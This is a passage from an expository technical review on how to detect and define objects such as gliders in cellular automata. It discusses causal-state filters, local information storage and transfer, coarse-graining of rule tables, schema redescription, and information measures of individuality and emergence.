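| 54 | 3, 3 | 8 labels, repeating every 4 cells and 4 steps | Two gliders and two stationary particles |
| 110 | 3, 3 | 14 labels, repeating every 14 cells and 7 steps | Several kinds of particle |
| 18 | 8, 3 | 2 labels, repeating every 2 cells and 2 steps | Particles that wander at random and destroy each other in pairs |
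| 22 | 10, 4 | 8 labels, repeating every 4 cells and 4 steps | Not examined |

In Rule 54, several of the gliders' labels also appear inside a beta in the same arrangements, so Rupe and Crutchfield describe the beta as a bound state of two gliders. In Rule 18, though, removing the background left more than the particles, for reasons they could not yet explain. They had to pick out the labels that stayed localised and persisted, and even then the particles had occasional gaps.

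### Scoring cells by rarity

Shalizi and colleagues used causal states to give each cell a single number, its local statistical complexity:

C = −log₂ P(s)

Here s is the cell's causal state and P(s) is the probability of that state, estimated from how often it occurs. For example, if eight background states each covered a tenth of the grid, their cells would score 3.3 bits, while a cell in a state that covered a thousandth of the grid would score about 10. Plotting the scores gives a map of the run in which unusual places appear dark.

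With cones of depth three, the same program made the particles stand out in both Rule 54 and Rule 110, whose backgrounds have little in common. It found the gliders of Rule 54, which are easy to miss by eye. It also found walls that wander between stretches of background in Rule 146 but none in Rule 22, although both rules look disordered. Depth two was often enough for elementary rules, since deeper cones did not change the states, but Rule 41 needed a past depth of five.

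The method also worked in two dimensions, on an automaton with four colours that forms rotating spiral waves. Using cones of depth one, the program highlighted the centres of the spirals and the boundaries between them. Shalizi and colleagues had also designed a measure by hand for this automaton, based on how sharply the direction of the waves changes from cell to cell. The maps produced by the two measures had a correlation of 0.69. This is better evidence than a map that merely looks right, although the same people designed both measures.

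Because the score measures rarity, identical gliders can score differently in different runs. Early in a run of Rule 110, there are so many particles that the background is unusual and appears dark. It fades as the particles disappear. Different kinds of particle can also have the same score, because the score discards the information in the causal states that tells them apart. Rupe and Crutchfield therefore regard complexity maps as a visual aid for people, who still have to recognise the objects themselves.

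### Storage, transfer and collisions

A cell's next state may be predictable from its own history, from a neighbour, or only from several sources together. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, measure these possibilities separately at every cell and step. Two of their measures are local active information storage and local transfer entropy:

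storage = log₂ [ P(next state | own past) / P(next state) ]

transfer = log₂ [ P(next state | own past, neighbour) / P(next state | own past) ]

"Own past" means the cell's last k states, and "neighbour" means the current state of one neighbour. The value is positive if the added information raised the probability of the state that actually followed, and negative if it lowered that probability.

For Rule 54, Lizier and colleagues estimated the probabilities from a run of 10,000 cells over 600 steps, with k = 16. They report these values, in bits, for a right-moving glider and for a head-on collision:

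| Cell | Storage | Transfer from left | Transfer from right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the glider | −1.09 | 2.02 | −0.90 | 0.03 |
| Where two gliders meet | −1.09 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.95 |
| One step after they meet | −3.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 | −1.19 |

Judging by its past, the cell on the glider would probably continue the background pattern. The state that actually follows has a probability of only 0.25 given that past, compared with 0.52 overall, so storage is about −1 bit. The left-hand neighbour is already part of the glider, and including it raises the probability to 1, a transfer of two bits. The right-hand neighbour is still part of the background, and including it makes the prediction worse.

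Lizier and colleagues call the sum separable information, and they interpret a negative value as information modification. A negative value means that the sources are misleading when considered one at a time, and the next state can be predicted only by combining them. In the collision, the sum becomes negative one step after the gliders appear to meet.

The same pattern held for Rules 54 and 110, and for an automaton other researchers had evolved to decide whether a row contains more live cells or dead ones. Gliders dominated transfer in their direction of motion. Storage was highest in the background and in stationary repeating particles, which this literature calls blinkers, whatever their shape. Collisions produced the strongest negative sums. Christopher Langton had suggested these three roles in 1990, but nobody had measured all of them. *JIDT* (2014), which describes a free software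 toolkit, includes scripts that reproduce the main results.

Storage is a poor way to find stationary particles because the background has about as much of it. A related measure, local excess entropy, compares a cell's past with a longer stretch of its future than storage does. In Rule 54, it gives 5.0 to 5.3 bits at the centres of alpha and beta, and 1.9 to 3.2 bits in the background. But it does not separate blinkers from the background in the evolved automaton, because the blinkers are no more complicated than their surroundings.

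The evidence on collisions is the weakest. The sum is also slightly negative at every second point along gliders that are not colliding. It counts some information twice, so Lizier and colleagues accept that it is a heuristic rather than a proper measure. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) describes first steps toward a replacement.

The word "transfer" can also mislead. Transfer measures what an observer who already knows a cell's history learns about the cell by looking at a neighbour, not whether the neighbour affects the cell. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) points out that the background of Rule 54 has almost no transfer, even though changing a cell there would change its neighbours.

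Averages of these measures can also guide a search for new automata. *Random Expansion Method for the Generation of Complex Cellular Automata* (2020) measured an average storage of about 0.6 bits in the background of a four-state automaton that emulates Rule 110, then used this value, along with similar averages for transfer, as a target when generating automata with more states. This is close to the suggestion in the comments on Altair's post to search for grids that score well and see what appears in them. But you can't tell from an average whether a grid contains objects. Rule 22 has a higher average transfer than Rule 110 (0.19 bits compared with 0.07), yet Lizier and colleagues found no coherent structure in it.

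### How much history to use

In *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008), the same three researchers varied k, the number of previous states in the history, on Rule 110. With k = 1, the gliders were no clearer than in the raw run, but at k = 6 they appeared. The background repeats every seven steps, so an observer may need six previous states to predict the next one.

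At k = 16, most of each glider disappeared again, leaving its leading edge, because once the edge has passed, a cell's own history predicts much of what follows. A stationary glider vanished completely for the same reason. The longer history therefore improves the estimate of transfer but shows less of the object. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, warn that too short a history is also a problem, since it can even reverse the apparent direction of transfer.

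Longer histories also need more data. With k = 16 there are 65,536 possible histories, and combining them with the next state and both neighbours makes 524,288 cases. A run of 10,000 cells over 600 steps gives six million observations, an average of about 11 per case, although many cases never occur.

Causal states have the same difficulty. Under a deterministic rule, the earliest row of a past cone fixes the rest of it, so an elementary automaton has at most 128 pasts of depth three, 131,072 of depth eight (the depth Rule 18 needed), and about two million of depth ten. In Life, the earliest layer is a square, so there are 512 possible pasts of depth one, 34 million of depth two, and more than 500 trillion of depth three. Few of these would appear in settled ash, but a random start passes through many of them before it settles.

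### From marked cells to objects

These filters do not all mark the same cells as part of a glider. In Rule 54, the older scanning filter marks points three cells to the right of where Lizier and colleagues found the misleading storage and strong transfer. Only Rupe and Crutchfield also define how marked cells form a persistent object. Life is a good test of their definition.

Empty space is no longer a problem, because it is the background and a block is a departure from it. A lone glider also counts as an object. Its labelled region drifts across the grid, and the definition connects the region at each step to the one before. Dead cells can be part of the glider if their pasts predict a different future from the one predicted by the past of a cell in empty space.

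But where the object ends depends on the depth of the cones. Suppose a grid contains only one block, and the past and future cones both have depth h. A dead cell within h cells of the block has part of the block in both cones, so it gets a non-background label. The object is a four-by-four square at depth one, an eight-by-eight square at depth three, and the whole grid at unlimited depth.

This also makes the object count wrong. The aircraft carrier forms one connected region and is correctly counted as one object, but the two touching blocks also form one region and are wrongly counted as one. At depth three, even two blocks with six empty columns between them would count as a single object. Deep enough cones would also join the gliders in a gun's stream. In a one-row automaton, an evenly spaced train of gliders that filled the row would repeat in space and time, so it would count as the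 background rather than an object.

The definition doesn't handle the damaged glider any better. Each step of the collision is close enough to the previous one to count as a continuation, so the definition joins both gliders and the debris into one object and doesn't determine whether the glider that comes out is the one that went in.

Rare objects are difficult for a different reason. If a past has occurred only once or twice, a statistical test may find no significant difference between its futures and those of a common class. The program then assigns the past to that class, and the object can be mistaken for background. A filter that learns from random runs also can't learn about objects that never appear in them, and Gosper's gun had not appeared in the census of random starts by late 2023.

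Rule 22 has a background pattern that is a real consequence of the rule but hardly ever forms or survives on its own. Neither Shalizi and colleagues nor Lizier and colleagues found any structure in random runs of the rule. Lizier and colleagues explain that random runs miss the pattern because a disturbance in it spreads without limit and leaves apparent disorder behind. Rupe and Crutchfield obtained their eight labels by starting the run inside a domain that Crutchfield and a colleague had already discovered by the older method.

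Calculating the causal states exactly would get around the shortage of data. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) does this for one-dimensional spin lattices, rows of idealised magnets that each point in one of two directions. For automata, Rupe and Crutchfield know of no way to obtain the local causal states except running the rule and counting what happens.

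## Deriving larger-scale structure from the rule table

The observer already has the rule table, but counting what happens in runs makes no use of it. A few researchers have tried to work out large-scale structure from the table itself. Some look for a simpler rule that describes the automaton at a coarser scale. Others look for inputs in the table that don't affect the output.

### A coarse rule that keeps pace with the fine one

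Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether automata allow the same kind of shortcut. Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and chooses a map P that turns each block into one coarse cell. P must discard something, so some different blocks become the same coarse cell. The method then looks for a rule B that predicts the coarse cells without any further information about the fine ones:

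```
fine row     -- T steps of rule A -->   later fine row
   |                                        |
   P                                        P
   |                                        |
coarse row   -- one step of rule B -->  later coarse row
```

The coarse-graining is valid if both routes from the top left to the bottom right give the same result for every starting row. In symbols, P·Aᵀ = B·P. Israeli and Goldenfeld set T equal to N, so that each coarse cell depends only on itself and its two nearest neighbours.

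Rule 146 is a good example because its runs look random. A cell is live at the next step if it and both neighbours are live, or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is live. Suppose P makes a coarse cell live only when its whole block is live. With blocks of two, P maps the rows 00 11 00 and 00 11 01 to the same coarse row: dead, live, dead. After two steps of Rule 146, the middle block is 11 in the first row and 10 in the second, which P maps to live and dead. Blocks of two therefore fail, because no rule B can produce both results from the same coarse input.

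Blocks of three work because three live cells in a row can only come from five live cells in a row. A live cell comes from one of the neighbourhoods 111, 100 and 001. If the first of the three came from 001, the second cell's neighbourhood would begin with 01, which never produces a live cell. If the first came from 100, the second would have to come from 001, and the third cell's neighbourhood would then begin with 01. So the first came from 111, and the other two must have as well. By the same argument, those five came from seven, and those seven from nine. A block is therefore all live after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all live at the start. The block rule B is thus Rule 128, in which a cell stays live only if it and both neighbours are live. Solid stretches of live cells lose one cell at each end per step, so an observer can predict when they will disappear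 without following the disorder around them.

### What the search found

If the coarse cells have two states, there are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 possible maps, excluding the two constant maps, which satisfy the condition for any rule but discard all information. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 14 maps for blocks of two, all 254 for blocks of three and all 65,534 for blocks of four. They also used a second search, which allows more coarse states. It assigns two block contents to the same coarse state, checks the condition, and merges any outcomes that conflict, repeating the check and merging until the condition holds.

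They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions that swap live and dead. In *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* (2014), Magiera and Dzwinel reported that the proportion of rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow filled in the map P one entry at a time and abandoned it as soon as it broke the condition. This let them use a laptop to search for every coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones, none of which needed blocks of seven, but still found none for the same 16 rules. Nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

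The count of 240 includes some coarse-grainings that are barely informative. Rule 110 never produces the string 01010, so this string can appear only in the starting row. A map that makes 01010 live and every other block of five cells dead therefore reduces Rule 110 to Rule 0, in which every cell is dead after one step. This map is valid, but it predicts only that 01010 will not appear after the starting row. Of Song and Grochow's 56 discoveries, 32 lead to Rule 0 or its counterpart, Rule 255, in which every cell becomes live. Some of the others are more informative. For example, Rule 22 reduces to Rule 128, although the filters of the previous section found no structure in Rule 22's random runs.

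### Predictable parts of unpredictable rules

Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut, except perhaps a superficial one, to predicting what they will do. An observer has to run the system or do an equally long computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that physicists rarely want every detail. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no general shortcut exists for it, yet it has a coarse-graining whose future is obvious. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore consider irreducibility a poor measure of physical complexity.

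The reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0 is weak support for this. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has a better example. Albert and Culik had designed a 14-state automaton that can imitate any other, leaving some entries in its rule table open. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these entries so that the cell keeps its current state. They then grouped the cells into blocks of two and found a four-state coarse rule in which no cell ever changes. The coarse cells mark three types of persistent structure in the original run and leave out its more complicated details. This is the closest that coarse-graining has come to finding objects, although the way the open entries were filled may have made it easier.

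Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic. Each live cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Counting the cars in each block of two cells gives three coarse states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The jam state follows from an exact condition on the rule, so nobody has to describe a jam in advance.

These maps discard two kinds of information. The first is differences between blocks that soon stop affecting even the fine run. In Rule 146, two pairs of six-cell blocks can be merged, leaving 62 of the 64 possible contents. With 11-cell blocks, merging can remove 652 of 2,048. This resembles the merging of pasts into causal states, but it is exact and needs no recorded run. The reduction to Rule 128 also discards differences that do matter to the fine run, so its simplicity depends on what the observer has chosen to ignore.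 Replacing a block with another that P also marks as dead can change the fine run without limit in space or time, but it never changes the coarse run.

### Two right answers for Rule 140

Andrew Weeks examined this dependence on the observer in a doctoral thesis, *Neutral Emergence and Coarse Graining Cellular Automata* (2010), and concluded that some large-scale models of an automaton are more useful than others but none is the correct one. For example, Rule 140 can be coarse-grained to either Rule 136 or Rule 204.

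Under Rule 140, dead cells stay dead, and a live cell dies only if its left neighbour is live and its right neighbour is dead. Each run of live cells therefore shrinks from the right until only its leftmost cell remains, and that cell stays live forever.

| Block that counts as live | Coarse rule | What the coarse run shows |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 136 | Solid runs that shrink from the right and vanish |
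| 01 | 204 | Fixed posts that never change |

Both maps satisfy the condition exactly, but the first shows temporary things and the second shows permanent ones. The second also misses every post that starts on the left side of a block, so moving the block boundaries by one cell changes which posts it shows.

The most useful description can change during a run. Weeks compared coarse rules by mutual information, which measures how much one can infer about the fine run from the coarse one. Rule 128 matched Rule 130 well early on, but Rule 34 matched it better after the run changed character. Weeks also allowed partial coarse-grainings, whose maps do not cover every case and can make mistakes. Some captured much more of the fine run than any exact coarse-graining.

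A test that allows only one right answer would reject one of the two maps for Rule 140 without good reason. It is fairer to decide first what the description should predict. For the two touching blocks in Life, "two objects" is the right answer if the description should predict which parts would survive without the others.

Israeli and Goldenfeld regard the choice of description as partly subjective and partly dictated by the system, since only some maps are valid. Using blocks of two cells and two coarse states, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules. For randomly chosen four-state rules, the success rate was about one in 16 million. They attribute the difference to the small amount of information in an elementary rule, whose eight bits generate the entire huge table for larger blocks. Choosing among the valid maps requires a further criterion, such as Weeks's mutual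 information or a score that David Balduzzi proposed.

### Inputs that do not matter

The second approach keeps the original cells and compresses the table. In Rule 18, a live cell always dies, whatever its neighbours' states, so four of the eight entries reduce to the single pattern ?1?, where a question mark means that either state will do. Marques-Pita and Rocha (2011), in *Schema Redescription in Cellular Automata*, call such a pattern a schema. They replace as many inputs as possible with question marks, provided the remaining inputs still determine the output. A second symbol marks inputs that can be swapped, so one schema can express a condition such as "at least one of these three is live".

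They used this to compare two rules for the density classification task, in which every cell should end up in whichever state was more common in the starting row. Each cell's next state depends on seven cells, itself and three on either side, so each rule's table has 128 entries. Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed the first rule, GKL, by hand. The second, GP, came from genetic programming, a method that breeds and selects programs.

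The two rules look very different when they run. GKL produces three kinds of background, and their boundaries allow six kinds of particle. GP produces at least ten backgrounds, which would allow 90. Yet GKL classifies 81.5% of random 149-cell rows correctly and GP 82.2%. The schemata show how similar the tables are. Marques-Pita and Rocha, in *Conceptual Structure in Cellular Automata* (2008), had already written out those for GP. These are the conditions under which a dead cell becomes live, with GKL reversed left to right so that the two line up:

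```
GKL    ? ? ? 0 1 ? 1
GP     ? ? ? 0 1 ? 1    ? ? 1 0 ? ? 1    1 ? ? 0 ? ? 1
```

Under GKL, a dead cell becomes live if its right-hand neighbour and the cell three places to its right are both live. GP also requires the cell three places to the right to be live, but the other live cell can be the right-hand neighbour, the left-hand neighbour or the cell three places to the left. Under both rules, a live cell dies under the mirror-image conditions, with live and dead exchanged. GKL is therefore a special case of GP, which nobody had noticed from studying their particles.

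Marques-Pita and Rocha also explain where the extra backgrounds come from. In GP, a cell will be dead at the next step if the cells three places away on both sides are dead, whatever the five cells between them contain. A pattern of widely spaced dead cells can therefore continue while other patterns run independently in the gaps. The same few patterns, interleaved in different ways, look like different backgrounds. In at least one collision, the particles that come out seem to behave exactly like the ones that went in. Marques-Pita and Rocha write that "underneath it all there may be a very similar animal", and conclude that a catalogue of visible patterns is no substitute for a description of the mechanism.

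This is a good warning against treating every visible boundary as a separate kind of object, but the argument has gaps. The collisions were judged redundant mainly by looking at them. Similar scores are also weak evidence that two rules work the same way, because several other rules for this task score about 82%. And the tables are more alike in their schemata than in their entries. GP changes the cell's state in 56 of the 128 cases and GKL in only 32 of those, so the rules disagree on 24 entries, almost a fifth of the table. Whether they count as "nearly the same" depends on the language used to describe them, as it did for Dennett's patterns.

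The schemata did help in a search for better rules. In 2008, Marques-Pita and Rocha searched only among rules that treat live and dead cells symmetrically and have four question marks in each schema for a change of state. They found one that classifies 84.3% of rows correctly, more than either GKL or GP.

### Predicting independence from the table

*How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata* (Pita, 2026) extends this from single cells to neighbouring pairs. In an elementary automaton, two adjacent cells share two of their inputs. The pair is coupled if at least one shared input matters to both updates; otherwise it is decoupled.

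The states of four consecutive cells determine the updates of the middle two, so there are 16 cases to check. For each update, Pita takes the schema with the most question marks. If several schemata tie, the case counts as "forced-decoupled" only if every combination is decoupled. Rule 18 has five such cases. With four dead cells, for example, both updates use the schema 0?0. The left update depends on the first and third cells and the right one on the second and fourth, so they have no cell in common. Rule 30, whose runs also look random, has no forced-decoupled cases.

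Pita counted these cases for the 88 elementary rules that remain when mirror images and live–dead swaps are treated as the same rule, then compared the counts with simulations. Each rule ran for 200 steps from each of 50 random starts on a ring of 101 cells, with the first 50 steps discarded. The counts from the table predicted the share of neighbouring pairs that were decoupled, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the rules identically.

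Part of that agreement follows from the definitions. The share of decoupled pairs is the total frequency of the forced-decoupled cases in the run, so it must be zero for the 22 rules with no such cases and 100% for the nine rules where all 16 cases qualify. If all 16 cases were equally common, the count would give the share exactly. The simulations therefore test how far real runs depart from equal frequencies. A fairer figure is 0.83, the correlation among the 46 rules that have at least one forced-decoupled case and whose schemata can be chained into a repeating pattern with free cells. Four rules with two to six such cases produced no decoupled pairs because those cases never occurred in their runs.

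Decoupling is also different from having objects. In Pita's detailed run of Rule 18, 26.1% of pairs were decoupled, and almost all of these, 25.4% of all pairs, were in the middle of four dead cells. The measure mostly identifies empty space, while the particles appear as coupled threads between the empty stretches. Rule 110 has no forced-decoupled cases, which puts it in the same group as Rule 30, although Rule 110 is famous for its gliders and Rule 30 has no known particles. Pita notes that the method does not predict Wolfram's four classes. He also notes that it uses one row at a time, so it misses backgrounds that alternate over time, such as Rule 54's. So far the method covers only elementary automata.

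### Why individual gliders are harder

A rule table is the same for every cell and every run. Analyzing it can reveal a scale at which the rule becomes simpler, or a kind of region the rule can sustain. But whether a glider is crossing a particular part of the grid depends on the starting pattern, so the observer has to look at the run to find out.

Coarse-graining does take the run into account, through P, but its fixed blocks suit stationary objects. Suppose we divide Life into eight-by-eight blocks, take eight steps at a time, and use one coarse state to mean "a glider heading down and to the right". The glider moves two cells along each axis per coarse step, so it will enter the next block if it starts near the far edge of its block, but not if it starts near the middle. Both cases begin with the same coarse state and end differently, so the condition fails. To fix this, the coarse state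 would have to record the glider's exact position and phase, which is nearly everything the fine description contained.

The condition must also hold for every starting pattern. A glider keeps going only if nothing hits it, so a map that discards small debris cannot predict exactly which gliders will survive. Weeks's partial coarse-grainings, like Dennett's shortcuts, allow for wrong predictions of this kind, so they suit objects better than exact coarse-grainings do.

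Searching for such maps in Life would take a lot of computation. With two-by-two blocks and two coarse states, there are again 65,534 maps, but a full check of each one covers about 69 billion six-by-six patches. A five-by-five block, just large enough for a glider and a border of dead cells, has 33.6 million possible contents, and a map must assign a coarse state to each of them. Weeks describes a way to find gliders in Life, but it relies on already knowing what they look like. A program checks every five-by-five square for a glider with its border, then searches the surrounding cells at the next step to find the same glider again.

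Even a successful coarse-graining would leave most of the five test cases unsettled. P labels each block of the grid but does not group the labelled blocks into objects. The coarse rule could perfectly predict the labels of two touching still lifes without determining whether they are one object or two. It can also predict the labels before and after a collision that damages a glider without establishing whether the glider that comes out is the one that went in.

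## Information measures of where an individual begins and ends

A coarse-graining labels pieces of the grid but doesn't determine which labelled pieces belong together. Several research groups have started from that question instead. They take a candidate, a set of cells that might be one object, and score how well it holds together. Most of these scores use mutual information, I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits that X provides about Y. I(X;Y|Z) is the same quantity for an observer who already knows Z.

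### Dividing the credit between system and environment

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a test for biological individuals that does not rely on membranes or reproduction, because ant colonies and viruses fit such definitions badly. They propose that an individual is something that carries information from its own past into its future. An observer divides the world into a system S and an environment E, and asks how much the two together reveal about the system's next state, S′. This total has four parts, which count towards three scores:

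| Part of the total | Where an observer can get it | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the system | Only from S | A* and A |
| Shared | From S or from E | A* |
| Complementary | Only from S and E together | A and nC |
| Unique to the environment | Only from E | nC |

A* = I(S′;S)

A = I(S′;S|E)

nC = I(S′;E|S)

Krakauer and colleagues call A* organismal individuality. It includes everything the system's state predicts about its own future, even if the environment holds the same information. Colonial individuality, A, leaves out whatever could be predicted from the environment alone. Environmental determination, nC, is what the environment adds to that prediction when the system's state is already known.

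Elementary Rule 60 gives a simple example of complementary information. Under this rule, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of the cell and its left neighbour is live now. If separate fair coin flips set their current states, an observer who knows only one of them can't predict the cell's next state better than chance, but an observer who knows both can predict it exactly. With the cell as S and its neighbour as E, the full bit of information about the next state is complementary, so A* is 0 while A and nC are both 1.

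A block in Life shows how the scores can locate a boundary. Suppose the grid starts either empty or with one block in a fixed place, with equal probability. If S is a single cell of the block, it predicts its own next state perfectly, so A* is 1 bit. But the other three cells predict it equally well, so the bit is shared and A is 0. A stays at 0 for two or three cells, then rises to 1 bit when S includes all four, because the environment then contains only dead cells. Adding some of those dead cells to S changes neither score. The smallest set with the highest A is therefore the block.

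Finding that set is harder than recognising it. In an earlier paper with the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) suggested enlarging the system step by step and treating any addition that does not raise its autonomy as unnecessary. An observer who used A and added one cell at a time would never get past the first cell of the block. The system can also grow too large, because A* and A never fall as it expands. For example, if a distant second block is present or absent independently of the first, the two together score 2 bits, more than either alone. Krakauer and colleagues accept that the scores cannot fix precise boundaries without a penalty for size, but they do not specify one.

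A patch that is empty in every run scores zero on all three measures because there is nothing to predict. The measures are harder to apply to a glider because each score is calculated for a set of cells and averaged over everything those cells might contain, and the glider soon moves out of any small set.

### Gliders and blank grids

Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, scores a particular outcome instead of an average. The first step is to measure how much the outcome reveals about its causes, which Balduzzi calls effective information. For a deterministic rule, it is

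ei = log₂ (possible inputs / inputs that lead to this output)

All inputs count equally, as if an experimenter had set each of them in turn. A Life cell has 512 possible neighbourhoods, including its own state, and 140 of them make it alive at the next step. A live cell therefore gives 1.87 bits about its neighbourhood one step earlier, and a dead cell gives 0.46 bits.

Excess information, written ξ, is the effective information of the whole minus the sum of its parts' effective information. Balduzzi calculates a part's effective information by replacing the inputs from the other parts with random noise. The inputs are divided into parts in the way that gives the lowest excess information after an adjustment for size.

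In Rule 60, a cell's next state gives 1 bit about its two inputs together and nothing about either one alone, so the excess is 1 bit. The excess can also be negative. Suppose two cells have the same two inputs, each becomes live only if both inputs are live, and both turn out dead. This rules out one of the four possible input combinations, which gives 0.42 bits about the inputs together. The calculation for each input alone gives 0.28 bits, for a total of 0.56, because it treats the two dead cells as independent evidence even though they are always in the same state. The excess is therefore −0.14 bits.

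Balduzzi found that excess information is negative for a blank stretch of Life, which is full of such repetition, and positive for a glider. The glider's excess was highest when the group of earlier cells was in the position that the glider's direction of travel required. Groups of cells that do not interact have an excess of zero or less, so two distant gliders do not count as one unit. The same reasoning should separate the gliders in a gun's stream, which are too far apart to affect each other within one step.

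Balduzzi also compared squares of the grid across longer stretches of time. One experiment fixed a three-by-three square on a glider and moved a second square around the grid's state twenty steps earlier. Effective information peaked where the glider must have come from. In another experiment, Balduzzi moved two such squares apart and counted how many distinguishable effects the 512 possible contents of the earlier square had on the later one. The number fell exponentially with distance and settled at five. Four corresponded to the phases of the glider, and the fifth to everything that never reached the later square. Nobody had supplied those four phases, so this is evidence that a calculation can recover part of the concept of a glider.

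Balduzzi's choice of candidates limits the evidence. The squares were the right size for a glider, the surrounding grid was blank, and the examples covered only a small fraction of the possible groupings.

### Candidates that change their cells

In 2016, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, listed three things that make living organisms hard to track. Metabolism replaces an organism's particles. Motility takes it to new places. The third is counterfactual variation: history might have gone differently, so a region that contains a bacterium in one run may contain nothing in another. Gliders also show motility and counterfactual variation.

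Biehl and colleagues think Krakauer and colleagues' 2014 approach can handle the first two, since an observer can assign different variables to the system at each step. But the scores average over all runs, so the same assignment must work for every run, including those where the glider starts somewhere else. Biehl and colleagues make the same objection to Balduzzi's approach. The objection seems less fair to Balduzzi, because his best grouping depends on the particular output and can differ between runs.

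Their own candidate is a spatiotemporal pattern, which is a list of cells at particular steps together with the state of each. A glider's list can name different cells at every step and a different list can describe it in another run. The pattern is integrated if

log₂ [ P(whole pattern) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …) ] > 0

for every way of dividing it into parts. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, uses the lowest value over all divisions as a score, called complete local integration. The intuition is that every part of a thing makes every other part more probable, as half an organism is much rarer than a whole one.

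Biehl points out that filters that mark unusual cells one step at a time don't identify which glider comes out of a collision. An integrated pattern covers a stretch of time, so an observer doesn't need to match the objects at one step with those at the next. In principle, the observer could score the glider before the damage, the tangle and the glider afterwards as a single pattern. It is unknown whether that pattern would score higher than one that also includes the debris. Biehl's thesis gives the integrated patterns only for tiny systems of two variables.

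Empty space can also pass the test, because its score can be positive. Suppose a Life grid starts from fair coin flips, and consider a pattern in which seven of a cell's eight neighbours are dead and the cell itself is dead one step later. Seven dead neighbours guarantee this result, but knowing only that six are dead leaves a one-in-eight chance that the cell will be live. Every part of the pattern therefore matters, and its score is log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. The score is higher where there is activity. A pattern in which exactly three of the eight neighbours are live and the cell is live one step later scores log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits.

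### A particle collider in Life

Where Biehl and his co-authors score individual patterns, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, test a feature V, which can be any summary of the whole grid. They ask whether V predicts the future better than the separate cells X₁, X₂ and so on. With primes marking values at a later time, their three criteria are

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′)

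Δ = maxⱼ [ I(V;X′ⱼ) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;X′ⱼ) ]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V;X′ⱼ)

If Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent, meaning that it carries information about the future that no single cell carries. If Δ is positive, V also carries such information about the future of some individual cell, which Rosas and colleagues call downward causation. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, V is causally decoupled, meaning that it predicts its own future but not that of any individual cell. "Causal" here refers to predictive power, which can be measured without an experiment.

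The Life experiment used a grid of 15 by 15 cells. For each run, a program picked two particles at random, each of which could be a glider, a lightweight spaceship (a larger ship that travels along a row or column) or nothing. It placed them at random positions, facing each other, and ran Life for 1,000 steps, which was usually enough for the grid to settle. V recorded which types of particle were present, regardless of their position or orientation. To find V′, the program compared the final grid with known particle shapes and sorted what it found into still lifes, oscillators, gliders, lightweight spaceships or nothing. Only 2% of the 50,000 runs left anything that matched no known shape.

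| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| I(V;V′) | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Ψ | 0.58 ± 0.02 |
| Γ | 0.009 ± 0.0002 |

The 225 cells, taken one at a time, contributed a total of only 0.41, the difference between the first two values. Ψ is positive, so the particle types pass the test for emergence. Γ is tiny but not zero, so Rosas and colleagues say only that the particles may be decoupled from the cells.

V came from a human catalogue, so the program contained a description of the glider before its first run. The experiment therefore confirms a candidate but does not discover one. *Greater than the parts*, a later review of the approach, fairly describes the result as a validation "in line with widespread intuition".

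Even as a confirmation, it is weaker than it looks. Because the starting positions were random, a single cell could carry little information about which particles were present, whereas V did not depend on position. Other summaries that don't depend on position, such as the number of live cells, might also pass. If the three types were equally likely, five runs in nine had at most one particle, so no collision could occur. An empty grid that stays empty adds as much to I(V;V′) as any other predictable outcome.

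Comparison with single cells is also a weak test, since nobody could recognise a glider from one cell. Rosas and colleagues give a stricter version of Ψ that subtracts the information in every pair of cells. There are 25,200 pairs, and each cell belongs to 224 of them. A pair provides at least as much information as the average of its two cells, so the sum over pairs is at least 112 times the published single-cell total of 0.41, or about 46. The stricter Ψ would be −45 or lower. The practical test cannot confirm emergence beyond single cells in this experiment, though gliders may still be emergent, because a positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence but not necessary.

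Rosas and colleagues also prove that a system has some emergent feature exactly when its parts jointly carry information about the future that none of them carries alone. Applying this test doesn't require a candidate feature. But when a system passes, the complete state of the grid qualifies as an emergent feature, as they acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't lead an observer to the glider.

### Probabilities in a deterministic universe

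The Game of Life is deterministic, so once the starting grid is fixed, every later state has probability 1 and every mutual information is zero. All the measures above therefore depend on a distribution over starting states or inputs, which the rule does not provide. Krakauer and colleagues begin with an unspecified distribution, Biehl and colleagues require one for the first step, and Rosas and colleagues built theirs from gliders and spaceships.

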